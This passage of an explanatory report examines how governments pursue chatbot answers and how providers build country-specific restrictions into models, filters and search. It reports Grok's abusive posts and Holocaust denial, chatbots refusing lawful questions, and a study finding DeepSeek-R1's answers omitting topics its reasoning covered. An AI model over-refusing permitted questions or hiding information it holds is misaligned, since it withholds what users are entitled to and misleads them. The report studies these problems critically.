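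The Mumcu posts suggest how a chatbot gets drawn into a dispute between officials and journalists. On 18 December 2025, an Istanbul judge blocked a journalist's reports about the stock market allegations, and courts blocked Grok's three posts on the same subject that month. Grok summarises what it finds online, so it may repeat a newspaper's allegation to anyone who asks. A government that wants to suppress the allegation then has to act against the chatbot's answers as well as the newspaper's report.

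These later orders are harder to justify under the human rights test than the July order. Vulgar abuse of someone's mother contributes little to public debate, although punishing it with prison would be excessive. Voters need to be able to discuss a claim that a minister's relative skipped an exam. If the claim is false, the minister has a good reason to want a correction, but a false claim about a job does not endanger national security.

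İFÖD's figures give little reason to think that judges examined this difference. Turkish courts issued 179 decisions under Article 8/A in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, and the number of blocked addresses rose from 828 to more than 6,300. The Constitutional Court has told judges to use the procedure only when content is unlawful on its face and clearly threatens public order. İFÖD found that judges had not applied this test in any of their 1,388 decisions between 2020 and 2025. İFÖD campaigns against these orders, often in fierce language, but it publishes the numbers and dates of many of the decisions it criticises.

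### France: a criminal case against the company

In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The Auschwitz Memorial drew attention to the post. Within days Grok was answering questions about Auschwitz accurately, according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025).

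Although later answers were corrected, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights group, filed a criminal complaint about the post in France, where denying crimes against humanity is an offence. Prosecutors in Paris were already investigating X over its algorithms. In February 2026 investigators searched X's French offices, and LDH welcomed the search as an essential step against hate speech in *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026).

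Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May they handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. The suspected offences include the denial of crimes against humanity "facilitated" by Grok, according to the prosecutors' statement (Parquet de Paris, 2026). The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings) under formal investigation.

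A formal investigation comes before any trial, and the judges may still decide that there is no case. If the suspects stay away, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under investigation in person, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In late August, Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under investigation, this time in a forthcoming book (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026).

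Holocaust denial is a small part of this case. *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026) also lists child sexual abuse images and deepfakes, and prosecutors suspect X of tampering with a data system. Even a conviction might reveal little about when a company is guilty of what its chatbot writes, unless the court deals with the Auschwitz post separately. Musk called the original investigation "politically motivated".

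If it does, the word "facilitated" will need explaining, because it treats Grok as a means of committing the offence but leaves open who committed it. The prosecutors would have to connect the denial to a decision by a person or a company, and xAI could reply that nobody there wanted Grok to write it. That reply is less convincing because xAI had learned in July, four months earlier, that Grok could produce praise for Hitler, and had apologised for it.

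### Poland: a complaint to Brussels

Poland's dispute arose from the same July update as Turkey's. Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2025) reports that Grok called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor, with an expletive, and "an EU puppet-master" in posts about his support for a recount of the presidential election votes.

Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the country might consider switching off X. On 9 July, the day of the Turkish order, he took a milder step and wrote to the European Commission. In the letter, described in Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*, he asked for an investigation under the Digital Services Act. He also hoped for a fine, arguing on the radio that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence".

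The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. It doesn't make insulting a prime minister an offence. The Commission would therefore judge how X had prepared for putting Grok on its network, and could do so without ruling on each insult. A spokesperson said the Commission took Poland's concerns extremely seriously.

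On 26 January 2026, more than six months later, the Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes an inquiry into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, a question close to Poland's. But according to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, the immediate cause was people's extensive use of Grok to make nude images of women and children, so what Grok had written about Tusk was probably not the reason for the investigation.

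### India: pressure without a court case

India's first prominent dispute over a chatbot's answer began in February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and posted a screenshot of the answer on X. Gemini had written that some experts described Modi's policies as fascist, but it answered more cautiously about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, replied on X that this violated India's IT rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

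On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to prevent their AI models from generating unlawful content. The ministry also demanded that platforms get government permission before launching unreliable models, but withdrew that demand two weeks later. The advisory's legal force was doubtful, but every large provider now knew what the ministry wanted and had seen from the Gemini dispute what could happen if they ignored it.

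India's IT ministry took notice of Grok in March 2025 after it answered Indian users with Hindi slang and abuse. That month, X also sued the government in the Karnataka High Court over Sahyog, a portal that officials use to send platforms removal notices. A platform that ignores a notice risks losing its legal protection for content its users post. X argued that officials were using the portal to bypass safeguards in India's main blocking law, such as written reasons and a review. The court dismissed the case in September 2025, and X said it would appeal.

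The lawsuit was about removal notices in general, but officials could use the same portal to send notices about a chatbot's public replies. The threat of losing host protection may be weaker there, because a company has no such protection to lose if a court decides that it is the author of what its chatbot writes, as the Munich court did with Google's summaries.

### How the enforcement tools compare

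| Case | Trigger | Law used | Target | Remedy | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, July 2025 | Insults to Erdoğan, Atatürk and religion | Insult and religious offences; Article 8/A for the block | 50 Grok posts | Blocking and removal | X deleted some and hid the rest in Turkey |
| Turkey, September 2025 | Not published | Article 8/A | Grok's whole X account | Blocking | X left the account visible |
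| Turkey, 2025–2026 | Allegations about officials | Article 8/A | At least 12 Grok posts | Blocking | Not reported |
| France, from November 2025 | False claim about the Auschwitz gas chambers | Offence of denying crimes against humanity | X, xAI, Musk and Yaccarino | Criminal investigation | Grok's later answers were accurate; Musk called the original investigation political |
| Poland, July 2025 | Insults to politicians; antisemitic posts | Digital Services Act | X and xAI | Request for an EU investigation and a fine | xAI removed posts and changed Grok's instructions |
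| India, February 2024 | Gemini's answer about Modi | IT rules and criminal law | Google | Public accusation, then an advisory | Google said it had addressed the problem |

Blocking is the only one of these remedies that takes effect within hours. Ankara's prosecutor obtained a blocking order the day after the posts appeared. In France, a prosecutor was still asking for Musk to be placed under investigation nine months after the Auschwitz post.

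Yurtsever points out that blocking also spares the authorities from having to find a developer inside the country, seize local assets or collect a fine from a foreign company. Anadolu Ajansı's *Yapay zeka uygulamaları birçok ülkede cinsel içerik ve istismar nedeniyle soruşturuluyor* (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether in January 2026 over sexual images rather than text. Both cases still show how easily a government can block a whole chatbot.

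Blocking a single account, however, requires the platform's help. X's pages are encrypted, so a Turkish internet provider can see that a customer is using X but not which account the customer is reading. When X ignored the September order, Turkey could either accept that or block all of X, which would have cut off millions of people, including many government supporters.

Turkey has been willing to restrict whole platforms, at least briefly. After police detained Istanbul's mayor in March 2025, the authorities slowed X and other major networks across the city for about 42 hours. Turkey also blocked the games platform Roblox in 2024, and the block was still in place at the end of 2025, even though Roblox had set up a Turkish company that May with 35 million lira in capital to meet the legal requirements. A company in xAI's position could reasonably conclude that hiding 50 posts is safer than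 refusing and risking similar restrictions.

### Why removing posts does not stop the model

Hiding the 50 posts did nothing to the model behind them, and the Ankara court had listed only the posts that somebody had noticed.

Grok stopped swearing at politicians on this scale because xAI disabled it and removed the instructions the company blamed. This fix took effect in every country at once, whereas the Turkish order applied only to existing posts. But the fix addressed only the fault xAI had found. Grok still repeated a Holocaust denier's claim in November and wrote posts about Turkish officials that courts later blocked.

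A government that wants to prevent the next unlawful answer therefore has to ask for a change to the chatbot. Such a request is easiest to defend when it is narrow, such as a ban on obscene abuse of named people. It is much harder to defend for allegations of corruption, because a chatbot can't reliably tell true allegations from false ones, and the simplest way to comply is to avoid the subject. Users would then lose answers that no court had examined. Faruk Çayır, a lawyer quoted by Stockholm Center for Freedom, warns that stopping AI systems from responding on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship.

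### What happens in private chats

Most of these cases involve chatbots that answer in public. Gemini's answer about Modi came from a private chat, but it reached the minister only because the user published a screenshot.

The cases are therefore very weak evidence of how often private chatbots break speech laws. They also can't show how often officials get what they want by contacting a provider quietly. Uraloğlu said Turkish authorities had met X's representatives and asked for removals, but did not say when. If a provider responds to such a meeting by making its chatbot avoid a subject, there may be no court order to find.

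Even the public record has large gaps. İFÖD counted 985 X accounts that Turkey blocked in the weeks after the Istanbul mayor's detention, but could not find the blocking decisions for 606 of them. It knew about those blocks because the accounts had visibly disappeared. A user whose chatbot declines to discuss a minister has no comparable way to tell whether a government requested the refusal, the provider chose it as a precaution, or the model would have declined anyway.

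## What do laws written for chatbots require before launch?

China regulates chatbots before the public can use them, whereas the authorities in Turkey, France and India stepped in after somebody objected to a chatbot's answer. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has to check its training data, test the model's answers against a list of forbidden content, and file with the regulator. The tests have published pass marks, and a chatbot can fail by refusing too many questions or too few.

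### The 2023 Interim Measures

China's basic rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other regulators, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt.

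Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", a list of official values promoted by the Communist Party. They may not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms "the nation's image", promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or "fake and harmful". Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect people's reputation, honour and privacy, and try to make answers accurate. Most of the political content was already illegal in China, since the article refers to content that other laws and regulations prohibit.

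Courts elsewhere have struggled to decide who the author of a generated answer is, but Article 9 makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content". A Chinese provider therefore can't argue, as Google did in Munich, that it only displays other people's information. The definition of a provider also includes companies that offer a model through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. A developer and a deployer can therefore both be responsible for the same answer.

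These duties apply no matter how many people read an answer, so they cover private chats. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the content to the authorities. If users do something illegal with the chatbot, the provider must act against them, keep the records and report that too. The authorities can therefore learn of a private chat from the provider even if the user never shares it. The duty to correct the model goes further than the Ankara court's order, which covered only existing posts.

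If a foreign service breaks the rules, under Article 20 the CAC notifies other authorities to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service.

### Filing with the regulator

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define that phrase. It clearly covers a general chatbot that will discuss the news, but it's less clear whether the phrase covers a tool that only writes product descriptions. The final text is narrower than the draft published in April 2023, which would have required an assessment of every service for the public, according to the Library of Congress.

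A provider with its own model files with the CAC. A company whose product calls a model that another provider has filed can register with the local branch instead. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had registered by 31 October 2026. Products already online should display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

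The system is growing quickly and had reached 748 filings and 435 registrations by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Foreign companies also take part. Apple Intelligence had completed a filing for Apple's tablets and laptops, according to a 9 November report listed among the related stories under *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), from the business news site Yicai (第一财经).

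For a chatbot that falls under Article 17, filing works more like a permit than a notification, because the regulator punishes companies that launch without the assessment.

### The list of 31 risks

The Interim Measures do not explain how a provider should show that its model complies. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, turned the duties into numerical tests in its technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Providers were to submit the results when they filed.

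A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as did some of the companies that must pass its tests, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

Both documents use the same list of 31 risks, which follows Article 4 closely:

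| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining social stability, spreading "false and harmful information" |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, gender or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Damaging someone's reputation or honour, invading privacy |
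| Services with special safety needs | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance |

The list has no separate entry for insulting a leader. A provider could classify such an insult under national image, under reputation or honour, or under the final entry in the first group, which covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. Because of that final entry, the list can expand whenever another law prohibits more content.

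The Interim Measures are binding. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, as "GB/T" indicates, but regulators use it to support filing and registration. Its main text includes a 90% pass rate for the model's answers and the rule on what to refuse. The list of risks and the detailed test methods are in appendices marked "for reference". Most providers have good reason to use the recommended methods, because they would otherwise have to find another way to satisfy the regulator.

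### Checking what the model learns from

The first checks come before training. A provider takes a random sample from each proposed source, such as a website or a purchased dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from it. The provider checks again after collection, using the same limit.

Suppose a provider samples 1,000 posts from a discussion forum and finds that 60 break the rules. The provider then can't train on any of the forum, including the 94% of posts that were lawful. The effects of this over-blocking are hard to see from outside, because a model that wasn't trained on the forum may answer a question about it badly without refusing.

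Providers then filter all the data they have collected. To check the filtering, the 2025 standard recommends that people review at least 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video) and that software check at least a tenth of the data. At least 96% of the items reviewed by people, and 98% of those checked by software, must be free of the listed content.

The 2024 document was stricter in some respects. TC260 banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, and required anyone building on another company's model to use one that had completed a filing. The 2025 standard contains neither clause, but it still calls for a "reasonable" combination of Chinese and foreign data when a provider uses foreign data.

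### The keyword library and the question banks

The provider also has to build its own test materials. The 2025 standard gives these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Material | Minimum size | Required coverage | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each risk in the values group, 100 for each kind of discrimination | No pass mark of its own; used for filtering and spot checks |
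| General question bank | 2,000 questions | All 31 risks | 1,000 answers checked by people and 1,000 by software; at least 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 20 for each of the 17 values and discrimination risks | 300 questions; at least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 20 on each listed topic | 300 questions; at most 5% refused |

The required coverage accounts for only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, and the provider chooses how to distribute the rest. The provider should update the keyword library at least once a week and the bank of questions to refuse at least once a month, presumably because new events create new forbidden subjects.

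The general question bank measures whether answers contain any listed risk. If this were the only test, a chatbot that declined every request would probably pass with a perfect score, because a refusal doesn't incite subversion, defame anyone or reveal a trade secret. The bank of questions that the model should answer is meant to prevent a chatbot from passing this way.

### One test, with the numbers

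Under the standard, a chatbot must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". To test this, the provider draws at least 300 questions at random from each of the two refusal banks, and people check the results.

To meet the 95% pass mark, the model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it is supposed to refuse. Under the 5% limit, it can refuse at most 15 of the 300 questions it is supposed to answer.

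Three imaginary models show how the limits work together:

- A model that refuses everything gets all 300 right in the first draw. It then refuses 300 in the second, where the limit is 15, and fails.
- A model that answers everything passes the second draw and fails the first.
- A model that refuses 290 forbidden questions and 16 permitted ones also fails, because of one refusal too many.

A provider needs some margin because the questions are drawn at random. If the bank is much larger than 300 questions, a model that wrongly refuses exactly 5% of it has about a 57% chance of passing that half of the test. A model that wrongly refuses 3% has about a 98% chance.

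A failed test does not automatically stop a launch under either document. The 2024 version allowed a provider that did not meet a requirement to record the failure, explain it and submit a plan to fix it. If the provider did the assessment in-house, three senior people, including its legal representative, had to sign it.

### Can the second bank prevent over-refusal?

The second bank includes questions on China's political system, beliefs, national image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. These topics are close to the forbidden content, so a provider cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid Chinese politics and history altogether. For example, a question about how the national legislature works would fit the second bank, while a request for a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the socialist system would belong in the first.

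But the provider writes both question banks. It can fill the second with easy questions and omit difficult ones from both. A company unsure whether it is lawful to ask why a particular policy failed, or whether a retired leader made mistakes, can leave those questions out of the test. The standard also doesn't define a refusal, so a deflection might count as an answer, as might a reply that recites the official position and nothing else. The second bank measures whether the model responds to permitted questions, which is only a small part of informing the person asking.

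The penalties after launch create a further problem, because companies can be fined for failing to stop or remove prohibited content, but neither the Interim Measures nor the standard sets a fine for refusing a lawful question. The Interim Measures rely for many of their penalties on China's Cybersecurity Law, and an amended version of that law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The fines are now much larger, and in particularly serious cases the maximum rose from 500,000 yuan to 10 million (about $1.4 million), according to Mondaq's *Key amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law*. The authorities can also shut down an app in severe cases, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

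Before launch, the two errors count equally, at 15 failures each. Afterwards, a company can lose its app over an unlawful answer, while a needless refusal annoys a user. Let *p* be the chance that an answer would be unlawful, *L* the company's loss from giving an unlawful answer, and *C* its loss from refusing a lawful question. The average loss is *pL* from answering and (1 − *p*)*C* from refusing, so refusing is better for the company whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *C*, that threshold is 1%. The company would then do better to refuse a question with a 2% risk, although 98 out of 100 such answers would have been lawful.

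In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) expect over-refusal for this reason. They also argue that an authoritarian government gets some benefit from tolerating criticism, because complaints reveal corrupt officials and failing policies before people protest. A company gets no such benefit when its chatbot helps a user criticise a mayor, but it still bears the risk. Its rules may therefore be broader than the government's, and the team's measurements of Chinese models' refusals partly support this.

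Companies also have some reasons not to refuse. With more than a thousand services to choose from, users can leave a chatbot that keeps declining harmless requests. The amended law also refers to reduced or waived penalties, and according to Mondaq's summary, a company can qualify by correcting the problem promptly or showing that it was not at fault. A provider with good records might therefore occasionally risk a borderline answer. On balance, the second bank probably stops chatbots from refusing whole topics, but it is too weak to make companies answer difficult questions readily.

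### Enforcement in 2026

In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI. In the first phase, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed over six million items, according to 崔 (2026), in *1.4万余款AI产品、2.6万余个账号被处置！网信办出手了*. The products, which included websites, apps and AI agents, outnumber all the services on the two registers several times over, so a large part of the market was evidently operating outside the system.

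These totals combine different kinds of violations without a breakdown, so they are not a count of political censorship. In *清理违法违规信息600余万条 中央网信办出手整治AI应用乱象* (2026), the newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报) lists the campaign's targets, which included failure to file or register, weak filtering, missing labels on generated content, and deliberate contamination of training data.

In September the CAC published ten enforcement cases, which the state news agency reproduced in 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). A company in Jiangsu province ran two websites that passed users' questions to several other companies' models. It had not carried out a security assessment. The local regulator gave it a warning, ordered it to correct the problem and told it to deal strictly with the staff responsible. In Sichuan, the regulator ordered a company to take down a small chat and image program inside WeChat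 because the company had neither labelled the program's output nor met the assessment requirement.

The published accounts of both cases mention a "content safety risk" but no unlawful answer. The Chinese regulator can act against a company for skipping the test even if its chatbot has never written anything illegal, whereas a Turkish judge needs a post to block. The penalty in Jiangsu was mild, though, and neither case shows how the regulator treats a company that files properly but whose chatbot then gives a forbidden answer.

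### Newer rules and a draft

China has since added binding rules for chatbots that imitate a human companion. They came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They forbid more kinds of content than the Interim Measures, including illegal religious activities and "historical nihilism", according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. "Historical nihilism" is the Party's name for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The ban is therefore comparable to a law against genocide denial, except that it protects the ruling party's official history. China Daily reports that the rules also provide for security assessments, algorithm filing and a "sandbox", a supervised space for trying out new services.

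The CAC is also drafting a broader change, which would replace its general rules for internet services from 2000. It opened a second consultation on the draft on 3 July 2026, and comments closed on 2 August. The draft has 94 articles and a separate section on services that use AI, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). It would also create a blacklist of companies that commit serious violations, and those companies could be banned from the industry.

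### The arguments for and against control in advance

The regulators officially give both safety and industrial policy as reasons for the rules. Article 3 of the Interim Measures gives equal weight to development and security and promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation. The introduction to the 2025 standard says that generative AI is useful but creates many new risks, and calls for a minimum level of safety.

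Wang Limei, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, made a more specific argument for the July draft on state television's news service, in 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). Wang describes approval before launch as control at the source, which keeps companies without basic safeguards out of the market. Wang also argues that platforms should manage content actively rather than rely on host protection to excuse themselves afterwards. The argument has some force for chatbots, because a test before launch can find a fault while the developer can still correct it easily. Providers also get more warning than xAI had in Turkey, since they can read the list of risks and the pass marks in advance.

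The main weakness is the list of 31 risks, because some of its terms are too vague to meet the legality condition of the human rights test, which is based on a treaty China has signed but never ratified. The 95% pass mark is precise, but the provider has to guess what "harming the national image" covers before it can write test questions for it. This objection doesn't apply equally to all the risks. Many democracies have rules against disclosing private information or trade secrets, and testing for these before launch would be much easier to defend.

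Controls applied before launch are also hard for outsiders to examine. Anyone can read the standard, but it doesn't require companies to publish their keywords or question banks. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user who receives a refusal sees it. No judge has examined the refused question, and the user has no order to appeal.

How strictly companies follow the standard is also uncertain. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's more demanding parts while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models often. The standard calls for a new assessment after every important update, but lets the company decide which updates are important.

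## How do providers change a chatbot's answers to fit local law?

China's standard sets pass marks for a chatbot's answers but mostly lets providers decide how to reach them. A provider can change the model itself by choosing its training data or by training it to refuse certain requests. It can also change only the software around the model.

This choice matters most to users in other countries. A restriction in the serving stack applies only to the provider's own service, as Liu and colleagues point out, while one in the model's weights (the numbers that developers adjust during training) is included in every copy of the model.

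### Restrictions inside the model

A provider can first intervene when it selects the training data. Leaving out a website also removes its lawful content, so this method can target sources and broad subjects but not a particular kind of insult. Users have no sign that anything is missing, and the gap remains when the model is used in other countries, although a search tool can partly fill it.

A government can also shape the training data without asking the provider for anything. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call the effect of training a model on text that remains after state censorship "censorship bias". They compared answers to the same prompts in simplified Chinese characters, the standard in mainland China, and in traditional characters, which are usual in Taiwan and Hong Kong. One of their measures was a classifier trained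 to tell articles in Baidu's censored encyclopedia from those in Chinese Wikipedia.

Chatbots' answers to prompts in simplified Chinese characters were more neutral, less opinionated and closer to censored text than their answers to prompts in traditional characters, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship. All seven models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, showed this bias on at least one measure. Differences other than censorship between writing in simplified and traditional characters may explain part of it. But the companies are American, so they are unlikely to have been deliberately complying with Chinese law.

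Post-training gives a provider more control. It can target a subject, a type of request or a tone, so a model can learn to refuse to write a poem insulting a king but still explain how the monarchy works. However, the model has to generalise from its training examples, so it may also refuse a history question that resembles the requests it was trained to refuse.

If a chatbot is trained to omit information, users are much less likely to notice than if it is trained to refuse to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 11.1% of valid responses, the reasoning contained keywords for the topic but the answer contained none. This does not prove suppression, because an answer can make the same point in other words. But the mismatch was most prominent for politically sensitive prompts,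 particularly those that mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to mobilise, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

Trained restrictions can also pass from one model to another. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's restrictions persist across languages and appear in models distilled from it, which are usually smaller models that developers train on its answers. DeepSeek's own filters can't explain the restrictions in distilled models, since those models can run without the filters.

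*R1dacted* (2025) offers a way to separate one developer's restrictions from ordinary safety rules. If R1 and several other companies' models all refuse a request, commonly one for harmful content, the paper calls this "global censorship". If only R1 refuses, it is "local censorship". The comparison identifies refusals peculiar to one developer, but it may not reveal whether a law, a company policy or a training mistake caused them.

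### Restrictions around the model

The easiest change is to add country-specific instructions. When a location check places a user in Thailand, for example, the provider's software can add an instruction, normally hidden from the user, not to mock the king. The provider can word the instruction narrowly, remove it within minutes and leave it out for users elsewhere. But the model may misapply it, as xAI found in July 2025 when a few lines of instructions made Grok abusive, and a persistent user may find a way around it.

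Filters work even when the model does not follow its instructions. An input filter checks the question before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer. Some filters are keyword lists, which are predictable but crude. For example, a list that blocks a president's name also blocks biographies and praise. Other filters use a second model to classify text by its meaning, which makes them better at recognising context but less predictable.

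In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied filters in five Chinese chatbots: DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Doubao and Baidu's. They argue that training a model to refuse is too unreliable to satisfy China's strict rules on its own. Chinese companies could also use the targeted censorship methods that services such as WeChat had spent years developing.

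At four of the five services, input filters blocked exactly the same questions in all five rounds of testing. Output filters were far less consistent. Of 349 questions whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 led to a block every time, according to Lantern's summary of the paper. This is probably because a model words its answer differently each time, so the filter checks different text. Baidu's chatbot hardly used input filters, and 78.6% of its blocks came at the output stage.

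Many chatbots search the web before answering, so a provider can also filter the search results, precisely targeting a website, a page or a search term. This is hard for users to detect, because the answer may read normally while drawing on fewer sources. Search filters can also block too much, a problem that long predates chatbots. Wallach (2011), in *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering*, tested Baidu, Google, Yahoo! and Bing with Chinese search terms and found that pornography filters sometimes blocked harmless terms because they shared common characters with pornographic ones.

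Finally, a provider can remove an answer when the user may already be reading it. Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still generating it, so an output filter may find a problem after most of the text has appeared. The app can then delete the text and show a refusal instead. According to a summary of a talk by Ablove, the researchers intercepted traffic between the apps and their servers and found that services had sent near-complete answers to the user's device before blocking them. The services had also sent search results from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, whose websites China blocks.

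Deleting an answer after it appears is the easiest restriction for users to notice, and it indicates that the model could produce the answer. It is also a weak way to obey a law against communicating something, because the user may already have read the answer. A provider can avoid this by holding back each answer until a filter has checked all of it, but users then wait longer.

### A separate national model

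A country's developers can also build their own model, which lets them combine all these methods. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) describes one example, Jais 3, built by an Abu Dhabi university and the local company Inception42. Its advertised strength is Arabic dialects, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence of a speech restriction.

The evidence of political tailoring is better for Russia. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused most often in Russian. This suggests that their developers adjusted them for a domestic audience. The refusal count is imperfect because it sometimes included answers in which a model didn't recognise the person.

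| Method | What it can target | Precision | What the user sees | Does it apply abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data | Sources and broad subjects | Low | Nothing, or a vague answer | Yes, in every copy |
| Post-training | Subjects, types of request, tone | Medium | A refusal, or an omission that is hard to notice | Yes, in every copy |
| Country-specific instructions | Anything the provider can describe in words | Medium, because the model may misapply them | Only the effect on the answer | Only if the provider uses them there |
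| Filters on questions and answers | Words, names and subjects | High for exact words, lower for meaning | Usually a standard refusal | Only if the provider uses them there |
| Filtered search results | Websites, pages and search terms | High for websites, lower for search terms | Very little | Only if the provider uses them there |
| Deletion after display | Whole answers | The same as the output filter | Text that appears and then vanishes | Only if the provider uses it there |
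| Separate national model | Almost anything | Depends on the methods used | Depends on the methods used | Only if people use the model there |

### Does a restriction stop at the border?

A provider can limit a filter to users in one country, but has to set it up that way. In February 2025, Ablove's team tested the five Chinese chatbots from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Lantern reports that blocking worked the same way in all three places and that the services connected to the same servers. China's Interim Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so the filters applied to users whom the law did not cover. Using one set of filters everywhere is cheaper and doesn't depend on location checks, which users can evade by connecting through another country.

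Restrictions trained into a model are harder to confine. Someone who runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on their own computer avoids the company's filters but keeps whatever restrictions the model learned in post-training. Further training may weaken them, but it takes skill and money. The Oversight Board warns that business customers may find it much harder to override a foundation model's restrictions than to add their own rules.

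The Board tested ten models through two cloud services and switched off the services' optional safety filters. The models still refused some requests, so at least some of those refusals probably came from training.

If a provider trains a restriction into a model, it could limit the restriction to one country by making a separate version for that country. It would then have to test and update both versions, and keep the restricted one from being used in other countries.

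### How many lawful answers does a filter block?

Filters often have to check every answer, so a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and 0.1% of them are unlawful. A filter that catches 95% of the unlawful answers but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would block 9,500 unlawful answers and about 200,000 lawful ones each day.

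| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful answers | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Lawful answers | 199,800 | 9,790,200 | 9,990,000 |

This filter classifies about 98% of answers correctly, but it blocks about 21 lawful answers for each unlawful one because far more answers are lawful than unlawful. It blocks 2% of lawful answers, and that rate would have to fall below 0.1% for it to block fewer lawful answers than unlawful ones.

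The company may still be satisfied. If an unlawful answer costs it 99 times as much as a needless refusal, stopping 9,500 unlawful answers saves as much as 940,500 needless refusals would cost, and the filter causes only 199,800. Those refusals mostly harm users, and this calculation includes them only if they complain or leave.

Stricter filtering eventually stops making sense even for the company. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of unlawful answers but wrongly blocks 5% of lawful ones. It would block 400 more unlawful answers than the looser setting, but also 299,700 more lawful ones. The company would gain only if an unlawful answer cost it about 750 times as much as a needless refusal.

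Checking fewer answers is a better way to reduce over-blocking. Suppose simple software could pick out 100,000 answers on sensitive subjects, including all 10,000 unlawful ones. If the original filter checked only these and its error rate stayed the same, it would wrongly block 1,800 answers a day instead of 199,800. The error rate would probably rise, though, because lawful criticism of a king is much harder to distinguish from an insult than a recipe is. All the remaining mistakes would also be on sensitive subjects, including politics, where wrongful blocking harms users most.

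### What OpenAI promises

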